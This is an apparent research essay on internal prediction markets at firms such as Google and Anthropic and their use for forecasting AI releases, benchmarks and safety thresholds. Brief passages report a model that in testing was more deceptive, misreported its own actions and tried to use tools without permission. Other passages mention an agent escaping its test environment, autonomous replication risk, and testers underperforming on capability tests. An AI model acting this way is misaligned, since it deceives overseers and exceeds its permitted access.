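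Intel used a betting pool instead of a market with continuous trading. *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (Gillen, Plott and Shum, 2017) reports a long field test in which employees' bets produced a probability for each range of sales. The resulting forecasts were very accurate, especially over short horizons. Cowgill and Zitzewitz count 46 combinations of product and period in the Intel test, compared with 78 in Ford's sales markets. Racetrack-style pools had done poorly in the Caltech experiment with eight outcomes, so the design details and the participants' knowledge probably matter a lot.

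### Deadlines at Siemens and Microsoft

The best-known example of a company market correctly predicting whether a deadline would be met comes from Siemens. Gerhard Ortner described it in 1998, and later authors have often repeated it. In the version Yagudin and colleagues quote, the internal market predicted that a software project would definitely miss its deadline, while the usual planning tools suggested that the company could still meet it.

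This is what an AI developer would want from a market on Model X. But it is only one project, and software is often late, so someone who predicted a delay every time would have been right here too. A fairer test would include projects that finished on time, to see whether their market prices were higher.

Microsoft also ran markets on project schedules, but there is much less evidence of their accuracy. Yagudin and colleagues point to an internal document listing the advantages and disadvantages of markets for schedules, sales and other uses. They found it more honest than the academic literature, but such a list doesn't show how often the prices were right. The building market at Carnegie Mellon is better documented, though it too forecast a single opening date. Google's 38 markets are still the best evidence from a scored set of deadlines inside a company.

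The published record may also be missing some of the markets' successes. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. They say one of those projects became a widely known failure, but they couldn't name it. Outsiders can't check these anecdotes, but if they are accurate, companies closed some markets for correctly forecasting bad news, and those forecasts never reached a published dataset.

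Another anecdote shows that a warning can be hard to score when managers may have acted on it. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders thought it would fail again. An executive joked about their pessimism at a company meeting, and management changed its plans and filled the job that quarter. As with the rescue of Model X, a low price on that quarter's goal would count against the market even if it had helped to prompt the change. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test such effects by randomly choosing which goals got a market, but Google had too few suitable goals for the experiment to detect an effect of plausible size.

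### Which AI questions resemble these markets

A contract on Model X's release date resembles Google's deadline markets. In both cases, staff control the result, management has announced a target, and the company can look up how often it met earlier targets. An AI developer could reasonably expect such a market to identify its riskier releases, but with prices that are too high until traders have seen many deadlines pass. No one at Google compared the markets with project managers' own estimates, so it is unknown which would be more accurate.

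The evidence is stronger for what happens after the release. A question about how many people will use Model X in its first quarter resembles Google's questions about Gmail users, where the market clearly beat the product managers' ranges. So does an ordinary firm's question about what share of support tickets an AI agent will close, if the agent has already been running for a few months. Before the agent starts, employees have to guess how customers will react to something new, as they did in Ford's feature markets.

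Benchmark scores are harder to match to a type of company market. The closest are Google's markets on product quality, such as the sound rating of its chat service. Their estimated optimism was 9 points, but there were only 22 of these markets, so the real figure could be zero or as large as for deadlines. Benchmark scores can also jump more between model versions than a sound rating is likely to between product versions.

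These records offer very little guidance on capability milestones. Hewlett-Packard's traders knew last quarter's sales, Koch's saw new economic figures every month, and Google's had watched the company fail to hire an executive six times. There may be no earlier cases on which to base a forecast of whether, for example, an agent will complete 8 of 10 sealed tasks by December. It would also be unsafe to correct the price by Google's 24 points. Google's traders were too optimistic about their own deadlines and too pessimistic about outside news, so the price could be too high or too low for a milestone that depends partly on the staff's work and partly on what is technically possible.

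## What people who ran these markets report, from Google to Anthropic

Researchers have measured the accuracy of company markets much more often than they have recorded what managers did with the forecasts. The main sources on how managers used them are the people who organised the markets, most of whom wanted the idea to succeed. Bo Cowgill founded Google's first market and later published research on it. Dan Schwarz founded Google's second and now runs a forecasting company. The critics have an interest too, since Yagudin and colleagues listed their own forecasting consultancy among the alternatives to a market. All these accounts are case reports, so they describe ways a market can help or fail but not how often either happens.

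### Google's first market and its failed public launch

Google's staff began trading on Prophit, the company's first prediction market, in April 2005. Cowgill had proposed it on a message board after reading James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, and engineers built it during the fifth of their working time that they could spend on their own ideas. The company's intranet home page showed the prices. According to Schwarz, about 20% of employees placed a bet over the next three years.

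Prophit's best-known success is the executive hire that Google completed after failing for six quarters. Cowgill says the traders' low price pushed managers into some hard decisions. This is the clearest report of a Prophit forecast changing a decision, but managers already knew about the six failures and might have changed course anyway. The market may have helped more by making another failure embarrassing than by giving managers new information.

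Google meant the internal market to be a trial run for a public product. Online gambling was mostly illegal in the United States, and each state could have claimed the right to regulate a public Prophit. Google therefore wanted a single federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), to oversee it. In 1993 the CFTC had issued a letter protecting the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange where people bet on elections. Google hired lobbyists and won the support of Microsoft and Yahoo. In March 2010 Cowgill and a colleague went to Washington to argue for the three companies' joint proposal. By then, many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on poorly supervised financial products. Congress tightened financial regulation that July, and the proposal failed.

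The team couldn't get engineers without a public launch to work towards. Cowgill and colleagues in China built Prophit's software into a social network for Chinese users, but that failed too. Three of the five main developers had left Google by the end of 2010, and the last contracts paid out in mid-2011. Cowgill wrote to the group in 2012 that "we should have treated the internal instance as a product in its own right."

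Prophit's closure is therefore weak evidence about whether its forecasts were worth having. But if executives had relied on the prices, they would probably have found somebody to keep the market running.

### Why managers turned down a better forecast

Schwarz came across Cowgill's email years later and decided to build a market that would serve Google's own managers from the start. He launched it as Gleangen in April 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had placed a bet, ten times as many as on Prophit, but Google had grown so much that this was only 8% of the company. The first questions were about the pandemic, such as when offices would reopen. Schwarz says the market several times gave a high probability to a new policy long before Google adopted it. He also found the same optimism about good outcomes for Google that Cowgill had measured, though he gives no figures for either claim.

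Attracting traders to questions about Google's main businesses took far more work. Schwarz created, traded in and settled over a thousand markets in 18 months while doing another job, and he once spent a weekend hanging flyers in office bathrooms. Google's policy still allowed staff a day a week for their own projects, but none of his three managers in this period approved of his using that day for Gleangen. More than 20 volunteers who helped him had the same problem.

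He also worked in supply-chain forecasting, which gave him a good test case for Gleangen. Google used demand forecasts to decide how many computers and how much power and land to buy for its data centres. If a forecast was too high, the company could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and if it was too low, major products could run out of computing capacity. Most of the managers in charge accepted that Gleangen would make the forecasts more accurate, but they didn't adopt it.

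Hundreds of people made or used these forecasts, and managers had incentives to make the process easier to explain, adjust and connect to other systems. Suppose the existing process produces a forecast that Google needs 10,000 new servers, 6,000 for one product and 4,000 for another. If the company cancels the first product, a planner can subtract 6,000 and explain why. A market price equivalent to 11,000 servers may be more accurate, but planners can't break it down by product. The process also determined which parts of the business would get scarce resources, and a more accurate total wouldn't have helped with that. An AI developer dividing its chips between training new models and serving existing ones could have the same problem.

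Cowgill had advised Schwarz to treat managers as customers and offer them help with each use of the market, as a business software company would. Schwarz now thinks he failed to do this. His diagnosis is plausible, but it also suggests that the market is only a small part of what an organiser has to provide.

Yagudin and colleagues estimate that a market costs between $1,000 and $40,000 in wages if 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on it. They roughly estimate that Google's first market cost $1.5 million, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million. If that covers the 270 questions in the published data, each question cost about $5,600.

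In the earlier example of Model X's launch event, moving the event after the price fell to 0.70 saved $100,000 on average. At $5,600 a question, a market would break even if about one question in 18 led to a saving of that size. Google would have needed around 15 such cases, and the public accounts describe one, the executive hire, though there may have been others that nobody wrote down. Wages also overstate the cost if staff would otherwise have wasted the time, as Yagudin and colleagues acknowledge. But traders have to watch prices constantly to avoid losing to someone faster, which takes more attention than updating a forecast every other week.

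A market can also be worth its cost without anyone noticing. If it made a company's decisions 20% better, managers might not see the difference and could drop it after the trial.

### Hanson's objection and the replies

Hanson answered the claim that company markets work well by saying it depends on what "worked" means, since the companies discontinued them. Hewlett-Packard, for example, seems to have stopped when its collaboration with Caltech researchers ended.

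His own explanation is that the markets were too politically disruptive. Yagudin and colleagues quote his example of a manager who volunteers to lead a hiring committee. She may want to hire an ally while appearing to look for the best candidate, and a market forecasting each candidate's performance would make this harder. Similarly, a manager whose project is late can say that nobody saw it coming, unless a market on the company intranet has priced on-time delivery at 0.20 for two months.

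The three authors disagree about this. Sempere thinks that if markets were as good as their supporters claim, companies would have kept them after the first trials and others would have copied them. He also points out that companies willingly buy software that forecasts sales or supply needs, so he puts more weight on high overheads, poor performance and a lack of suitable questions than on office politics. But a sales model rarely embarrasses a manager in front of her colleagues, so its popularity is weak evidence against Hanson's view.

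Sempere also argued that if markets were worthwhile, Google and Microsoft would already be using them. Google's Gleangen had been running for a year and a half when he wrote this in October 2021, but it was still a volunteer project that few managers would pay for, so its existence only partly weakens his argument.

Yagudin replied that companies ignore plenty of good management techniques, so low adoption proves little. He still advised against a company-wide market because it could hurt morale. People who bet against a colleague's project have a reason to hope it fails, and a public ranking shows everyone who is losing. Lifland wasn't sure how to interpret the closures and suggested starting with whatever took the least staff time.

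A former member of the Good Judgment Project, which studied how well volunteers could forecast world events, also found that most organisations gave up. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* cites research that lists bureaucratic politics among the main reasons large intelligence organisations haven't adopted them.

The individual cases support different explanations. Hanson's account fits the four companies where senior managers reportedly closed or restricted a market after it forecast bad news. The supply-chain managers seem to have had ordinary reasons for preferring another process, although Schwarz also thought his project exposed them to some risk. Prophit closed mainly because Google couldn't launch it to the public. Nobody has surveyed enough companies to say which explanation is most common.

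### Waymo's restricted safety metrics

Before starting Gleangen, Schwarz tried to build a market at Waymo, the self-driving car company that began as a Google project. Its engineers measured safety using real driving, simulated driving and statistical models. The company had about 1,000 employees, and parts of it had access to different data and defined the same measures differently.

At Waymo, Schwarz was working on a measure of collision risk during a particular manoeuvre. When he asked engineers how much their projects would improve it, their answers varied widely, even though the company partly based its engineering priorities on such estimates. He built a prototype market in which staff forecast the safety metrics, and showed the results to every senior manager who would meet him.

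One vice-president said the forecasts would help communicate the metrics across the company's divisions, but that this conflicted with his division's goal of restricting the information. Waymo had tightened access to its data after suing Uber in 2017 over technology that a former engineer had allegedly taken. Schwarz found no support among managers and returned to Google less than a year after joining.

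Besides protecting his position, the vice-president was concerned that a market would reveal sensitive information to its traders. Every trader who saw a contract on whether the collision rate on left turns will fall below 2 per million miles by June would learn which manoeuvre is causing trouble and roughly how much. They could also infer from a price of 0.15 that the engineers don't expect to fix it soon. An AI developer would reveal at least as much with a contract on whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The developer could limit trading to staff who already have access, but this might leave only a dozen people, who could talk to each other instead.

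Waymo also missed a deployment target that resembles those of AI developers. In 2009, Google co-founder Larry Page challenged the team to drive ten 100-mile routes autonomously within two years, and it finished three months early. In 2015, he asked for 1,000 driverless rides a week within one year. Five years later, Waymo was completing about 50 to 200 a week.

Schwarz speculates that a company-wide market on the second target, had one existed, might have led an executive to ask why traders doubted it and to change course. Four years after the deadline, Waymo was still at no more than a fifth of the target, which suggests a hard technical problem that more attention in 2015 might not have solved. Traders might also have been too confident, because the team had met its first challenge early and Google's staff overpriced bets on meeting their own deadlines. An accurate low price could still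 have helped anyone whose plans depended on the date, even if it couldn't speed up the project.

### Google's contest on language models

By early 2022, Schwarz believed that developing large language models well was the most important challenge Google faced. He met the heads of the teams working on LaMDA, and together they planned markets on technical milestones, such as the number of parameters in the next LaMDA model. They also planned markets on when Google would add language models to its products, including one on whether Gmail would have a language model by spring 2023. Google funded prizes, and the LLM Forecasting Contest began around mid-2022.

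About six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's executives rushed to respond. Schwarz says that employees who built or used LaMDA were much less surprised than management. The contest's participants included people with relevant knowledge, but its questions were about Google. He thinks executives would have wanted to know whether Microsoft would put a language model into Outlook by spring 2023, and how large OpenAI's next GPT model would be.

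Schwarz doesn't report how accurate the contest's forecasts were or whether anyone used them. He left Google in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, so his view of what executives needed that winter is partly an outsider's.

Gleangen survived and became Schwarz's full-time job in early 2022. Soon after the contest began, it became a staffed part of Google's behavioural economics team. In August 2024 the team was still trying to make the forecasts useful to senior managers. By then, researchers had also used Gleangen's questions to test one of Google's language models. There appears to be no later public account of the market's status.

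### Whether rivals are easier to forecast

Schwarz concludes that a company should ask its market about competitors, because such questions avoid nearly all the problems of forecasting its own progress. Google's engineers can't delay a Microsoft product to win a bet, and no Google manager looks bad if Microsoft is late. The questions don't expose unfinished work at Google, and the answers usually become public.

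The drawback is that staff know much less about rivals. Suppose public information gives a 50% chance of an on-time release both for Model X and for a rival's model. By combining what they know, the developer's staff can reach an estimate of 85% for Model X, but only 55% for the rival's model. If these estimates are well calibrated, the expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to about 0.13 for Model X, but only to 0.2475 for the rival's model. The improvement is almost 50 times as large for Model X, which is also the question on which the market causes the most trouble.

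Even a modestly accurate forecast of a rival's launch could still change executives' plans, because they receive regular reports on Model X but may have nobody whose job is to estimate when a rival will launch. Engineers who train language models can also judge a rival's published results better than most outsiders. Schwarz's account suggests that Google's researchers thought in early 2022 that a useful chatbot was already technically possible. If so, executives could have learned of that opinion through a market, even if nobody at Google knew OpenAI's plans.

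A market could have predicted ChatGPT's release only if somebody had thought of the right question. OpenAI released ChatGPT with little warning, and a market on the next GPT model's parameter count wouldn't have predicted it. That contract would also have been hard to settle, because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023. Google could look up the answer to the equivalent question about LaMDA.

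Internal markets also face more competition on questions about rivals. Yagudin and colleagues prefer outside forecasters for questions that require little knowledge of the company. In 2021 they estimated that a Metaculus tournament or large question set would cost about $1,000 to $5,000, and that subsidizing a single Polymarket question would cost $500 to $3,000. Public markets now cover the release dates of leading AI models, and a company can read those forecasts for free. A company that doesn't want to reveal what it is worried about can buy confidential forecasts from a consultancy instead.

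AI forecasters can answer many of these questions too. In 2024 Schwarz wrote that AI forecasts were much less accurate than those of human crowds, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. They work from public information, so they are most likely to replace staff on the questions Schwarz recommends. Staff keep a clearer advantage on questions about their own company's unpublished test results.

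Schwarz's advice is therefore good for starting a market. Questions about competitors are safe, may interest executives, and give traders some practice, but they make much less use of the private knowledge that justifies an internal market.

### Anthropic's market

Apart from Google, Anthropic is the only leading developer of language models that has publicly announced an internal prediction market. Keri Warr, an engineer at Anthropic, described it in June 2024 at Manifest, a forecasting festival. The programme lists three principles: simplicity, a focus on decision-makers, and a balance between collaboration and competition.

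The focus on decision-makers matches Cowgill's advice to Schwarz. The balance between collaboration and competition matters because trading rewards people for keeping news to themselves. If a safety tester at Anthropic learns that a model has failed a test, she makes the most money by betting before she tells anyone, because her bet is worth very little once the news is out. Her colleagues, however, are better off if she tells them at once. An organiser could reduce this conflict with small prizes or a rule that staff must share certain results before trading, but the programme doesn't describe how Anthropic handles it.

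Anthropic doesn't appear to have published anything since then about the market's questions, the number of traders, its accuracy or any decision it influenced. It isn't publicly known whether the market is still running. So far, its existence shows only that staff at a leading AI developer considered the idea worth trying.

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, also spoke at the festival, about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. At the time, the policy committed Anthropic to having certain safeguards in place before it developed or released models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic therefore had to forecast both when a capability would arrive and how long its safeguards would take to prepare. Mann (2024), *Manifest Speech 2024*, gives the example of a capability expected in two years whose safeguards will take three years to prepare, which would delay a responsible release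 by a year.

Mann also gave probabilities for questions that a market could have traded on. Anthropic's tests had found that its Claude 3 model did not reach the next danger level, but the company put a 30% chance on the model meeting its criteria for autonomous replication (roughly, copying itself and spreading without human help) if testers had done more fine-tuning and written better prompts. He didn't mention the internal market or suggest using one to make such estimates.

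### How a market could help with safety planning

Suppose a developer runs contracts on Mann's two forecasts, one on whether a model will reach a dangerous capability threshold by the end of June and the other on whether the safeguards will be ready by then. The first trades at 0.40 and the second at 0.70.

The company mainly wants to know the chance of reaching the threshold without the safeguards. If the two events are independent, it is 0.40 × 0.30, or 12%. But the two prices are consistent with any chance from 0% to 30%. It is 0% if the safeguards are certain to be ready whenever the model reaches the threshold, and 30% if they are late only when progress is unexpectedly fast. The organiser should therefore add a contract on the combination: "By 30 June, a model reaches the threshold while the safeguards have not passed review."

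Regular testing would make these contracts easier to settle. Mann said that Anthropic tested its models every three months and whenever training compute reached four times that of the last model tested. A contract could pay out on the result of the next scheduled test, which would also avoid tying up traders' points for years.

However, the result depends on how hard the testers try. Anthropic estimated that extra fine-tuning and better prompts could have changed the result for Claude 3. A tester who has bet that the model will stay below the threshold can improve her chances by stopping early, and others may not notice. The company would at least have to bar testers from betting on their own tests, which would remove the best-informed traders. It could still collect the testers' probability estimates separately and pay them for accuracy only when another team repeats the test.

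As with the rescue of Model X, managers might see a high price on the combined contract and move engineers to the safeguards, and the gap may then never appear. The company would need a record of what the managers did to tell this success from a false alarm.

### Smaller steps for AI companies

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote their report for Upstart, a lending company that uses AI to assess borrowers, but some of their suggestions would also suit a larger AI developer. One is a market where engineers and data scientists forecast how much a new source of data will improve the company's models. The result is known quickly, different people have different relevant knowledge, and a wrong forecast causes little embarrassment. Schwarz wanted something similar at Waymo, where the forecasts would have helped to choose between projects.

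Lifland preferred to start with the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The method resembles the repeated poll that did well in the Caltech experiment. If Delphi proved useful, the company could try a small market, and only later move to sensitive questions such as project deadlines.

Sempere liked a design in which employees state a probability and a program places the bets for them. Suppose three employees have 100 points each and put the chance that new data will raise a model's score at 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard betting formula, the forecast is the average of their probabilities weighted by their points, which is 0.60. If the score rises, the program multiplies each person's points by their probability divided by 0.60, leaving them with 150, 100 and 50. If it doesn't rise, they have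 25, 100 and 175. The most accurate person then has more influence on the next question, and nobody has to watch prices at work. With only a few questions, though, luck will determine much of that influence.

### Meta's test of Takes

Employees at Meta, which also develops AI models, have recently been betting with each other, but apparently for a different purpose. *Meta employees test prediction-market app, WSJ reports*, a November 2026 Reuters story by Jayaprakash, describes an app called Takes, in which staff bet "cred" instead of money. The app isn't open to the public, and it is unclear whether Meta will release it.

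Earlier documents suggest this is a product test. NPR's *Meta plans to release AI-powered prediction market app, documents show* (2026) describes plans for a public play-money app called Arena, with employees trying a prototype before the launch. Takes may be the same project under a new name. Neither report mentions managers using the prices or questions about Meta's own models, so the test isn't evidence of internal forecasting. However, Prophit also began as a product test, and it produced forecasts about Google's goals.

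Meta launched an earlier forecasting app in 2020 and closed it after two years because of the cost of choosing and writing questions by hand. For its new app, Meta wants its Llama language model to write the questions and decide the outcomes. This could save a company organiser much of the work that Schwarz did on his thousand markets. But a model could misjudge an unclear event, such as a limited release, so staff would need a person to appeal to.

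### Markets that outsiders run

If a developer closes its internal market after bad news, people outside the company learn nothing from it. In 2026 the AI researcher Samuel Albanie called for outsiders to set up markets on incidents at AI labs. These markets don't need a lab's permission, and managers who dislike the price can't shut them down. Customers, journalists and regulators could also read the forecasts.

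Outsiders would have to judge the chance of a serious security incident at a lab from published test results and past failures, and they would often learn of one only if the lab disclosed it. If a contract is on whether a lab will *have* an incident by December and the lab keeps one secret, the organiser will wrongly settle it as "no". A contract on whether the lab will *disclose* an incident is easier to settle, but it makes a secretive lab look safer than an honest one. If the lab agreed, an independent inspector with access to its records could decide the outcome instead.

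The lab's employees would be best placed to correct the price. An engineer who has just seen an agent break out of its test environment could buy "yes" at 0.10 before anyone else knows. She would warn the public by trading, but she would also be using her employer's confidential information for her own profit.

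## How surveys, public markets and machine forecasters have done on AI progress

An AI developer can get forecasts of AI progress without asking its staff to trade. Researchers publish surveys, anyone can read Polymarket's prices for free, and a language model will estimate a probability for about a dollar. An internal market is useful only if it is more accurate than these sources or covers questions they can't.

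### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared 421 people's forecasts with the actual results. Five of the questions were about the best score any model would reach on a particular benchmark.

The starting scores in the table include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which some people didn't have when they answered. The last column is the median forecaster's expected gain divided by the actual gain, so 100% would be exactly right.

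| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
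| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. But the RE-Bench result comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher.

On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters were off by only 7 points, but they expected a gain of 16 points and the actual gain was 9. They argued that coding suits models trained to reason, that developers work hard on this test, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and couldn't fully explain why scores stopped near 80%. But all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecaster was expecting one model to do slightly better than all of those models combined.

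Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 points. Some didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. A developer's staff would have known more about what their company intended to publish.

The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models, which resemble the capability milestones a developer might ask its own staff about. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy level would too, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological and similar weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to judge skill.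 A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

Forecasters made their largest error on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from the previous August, while the total at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Tripling $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, so forecasters also underestimated growth. But finance staff at these companies would at least have started from the right number.

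These forecasters were unusually interested in fast AI progress. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and X, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They still underestimated revenue and two of the five benchmarks by a wide margin. People who expected such machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, also concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

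A staff market on benchmark records would therefore have to beat a free survey that was nearly right on two benchmarks out of five. It would have a better chance of beating outsiders' forecasts of Model X's own score. Survey respondents predicted the best score by any company, and with several developers competing, one disappointing model had little effect on the record. A single model's score is harder for outsiders to predict, and its developer's staff can watch it improve during training.

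### How much people bet on AI models

Betting on AI releases has grown quickly. The Information reported that bets on one OpenAI model neared $10 million. Most contracts attract far less, according to Struct and Orrery, two sites that track Polymarket. The figures below come from Struct (2026), Struct's pages on *Will GPT-6 be released by June 30, 2026?* and the same question for December, and Orrery's pages *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?* and *The market moved*. Each page records the volume on a different date, and some totals later grew.

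| Contract | Volume | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June 2026 | $1,860,000 | not given |
| OpenAI has the best model at the end of April 2026 | $395,600 | not given |
| Claude Mythos is public by 30 April 2026 | $285,000 | 900 |
| GPT-6 is public by 30 June 2026 | $124,322 | 687 |
| GPT-6 is public by 31 December 2026 | $48,000 | 492 |
| OpenAI's Astra scores at least 40% on Humanity's Last Exam | $822 | not given |
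| OpenAI's Astra scores at least 50% on Humanity's Last Exam | $90 | not given |

Traders bet far more on which company would lead than on how well a model would do. Two contracts covered whether Astra, the model that became GPT-6 Astra, would score above 40% and above 50% at launch on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. They traded at 0.79 and 0.50, which implies a 29% chance of a score between 40% and 50%. But one of the contracts had only $90 staked on it, so one or two people could have set its price. Public markets are therefore a weak alternative to an internal market for the benchmark questions that a developer might ask its staff.

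Even release contracts with hundreds of traders can see little trading for long periods. On 25 April 2026, Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* (2026) listed its contract at 57 cents, down 14.5 points on a day with only $141 of trading. One person selling may have caused the drop, but a developer that saw it might have suspected that OpenAI was in trouble. Trading picked up nearer the launch, and in August Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* showed ten related contracts with a combined $16,300 of trading in a day.

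Polymarket's contract on Claude Mythos shows how much a market's outcome can depend on the definition of a release. News of the model leaked on 26 March, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing it with early users. The contract paid "yes" buyers only if the general public could use Mythos by 30 April. Anthropic's preview that month was private, so someone who correctly predicted an April launch could still lose. Traders eventually priced "no" at 99.9 cents. They knew from the leak that the model existed, but only people at Anthropic and its partners could have known how narrow the first release would be.

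Contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI) have an even bigger problem, because their outcome can depend as much on a company's choice of words as on its technology. According to The Information, Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing in the following year that it had developed AGI, but OpenAI could make the announcement early for publicity or avoid it for legal reasons. Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036, and nobody can score that forecast yet.

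There appears to be no published calibration study of public markets on AI releases. Such a study would need to cover many AI models, because contracts with different deadlines for the same model mostly resolve the same way.

### Two OpenAI releases and what outsiders couldn't see

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI revealed a model called Astra, which it described as its next major model. On 7 August it said it was slowing the release because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical cybersecurity capabilities. The table shows how traders reacted. The first prices come from a 14 August copy of Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), and the later ones from 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

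| Public release by | Volume by 14 August | Price on 14 August | Price around 19 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | $63,225 | 0.01 | not reported |
| 31 August | $46,116 | 0.13 | not reported |
| 15 September | $13,473 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 30 September | $27,965 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 31 October | $10,639 | 0.89 | not reported |

On 14 August, these prices implied a median release date of about 19 September. Willison recorded that OpenAI began a staged release on 3 September. If paying users got access within days, as planned, the median was about two weeks too late, and the Brier score on the contract for 15 September would be 0.36 for the 14 August price and 0.17 for the price five days later.

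This is a respectable forecast, given that traders had to guess how long OpenAI's extra safety work would take. By 14 August, however, they had put two-thirds of the money on the two August deadlines, which weren't the dates that mattered, and only 8% on 15 September. An internal market could have done better if the employees working on the safeguards had traded, because they could see how much work remained.

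Staff knowledge might have helped less with the next model. On 4 September, Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) opened with quoted chances of 29% for a release by 31 October and 74% by 31 December. People had traded only $1, so these were opening offers and hardly reflected the views of a crowd.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch at the end of September, according to Jawa Pos' *OpenAI Hentikan Peluncuran Versi Terbaru Usai Pengujian Mengungkap Masalah Keselarasan dan Otorisasi* (2026), an Indonesian report that drew on The Guardian. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at telling users what it had done, and it had sometimes tried to use outside tools without permission. OpenAI continued to prepare other models that met its standards, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Paying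 users and outside programmers got access the same day, according to Rojas' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

The October contract should therefore have paid nothing and the December contract should have paid out. The opening quotes would score 0.08 and 0.07, which is very good, but with $1 traded this could easily be luck.

An internal market might have started out less accurate. Suppose OpenAI's staff knew about the October plan in early September, before anyone knew it would fail, and traded that contract at 0.70. Their Brier score would have been 0.49. Once the test results came in, the safety testers could have sold until the price was close to 0, perhaps days before the public heard anything. The internal price would have been most useful in those days, when the marketing team could have seen it and stopped preparing a launch.

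The cancellation also shows why a company needs different contract wording from a public market. Polymarket's December contract covered any Astra model numbered 6.1 or higher, so the launch described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* fits it, even though GPT-6.1 never came out. That wording suits a trader who wants to know when OpenAI's next top model will arrive, but a manager who had promised GPT-6.1 to a customer would have needed a contract on that particular model.

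Public market prices may sometimes reflect what staff know. In *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, Drew reports suspiciously well-timed bets on GPT-5.2. But a company can't rely on such leaks as a substitute for an internal market.

### Forecasts from inside AI developers

In an official public forecast, Anthropic told the White House's science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, says no other AI company appeared to have an official date for AGI.

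The forecast is hard to score as Anthropic wrote it, so a Redwood Research post suggested counting it as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't automate any of the following: almost all AI research and development, almost all the remote scientific work of a typical company in most fields, or most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The post's author put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

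Anthropic didn't give a probability. If "we expect" means 50%, its Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives on time. The 6% forecast will score 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does. The 6% forecast therefore has the lower, and so better, expected score if the true chance is below 28%. One question can't show who forecasts better, but a developer and a named critic are rarely on record about the same event.

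The critic relied mainly on trends, including the trend in METR's estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research expected this trend to reach 16 hours by the end of 2026, but the research organisation METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours that spring. The 6% may therefore have been too low, although completing well-defined test tasks is a long way from automating a research laboratory.

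A shorter-term forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already failed. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025, and Redwood Research concluded that this hadn't happened. Redwood also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure, since AI can write most of the lines without speeding up the work much.

Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are judgements about the present rather than forecasts. In late 2025, according to Redwood Research, Anthropic's employees thought that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster. In an internal survey in April 2026, the average answer (a geometric mean) was that AI made them four times as fast at coding. Nobody has checked these estimates against a direct measurement of the same people. An experiment by METR found that AI made programmers 4% to 20% faster, but METR thought this was too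 low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

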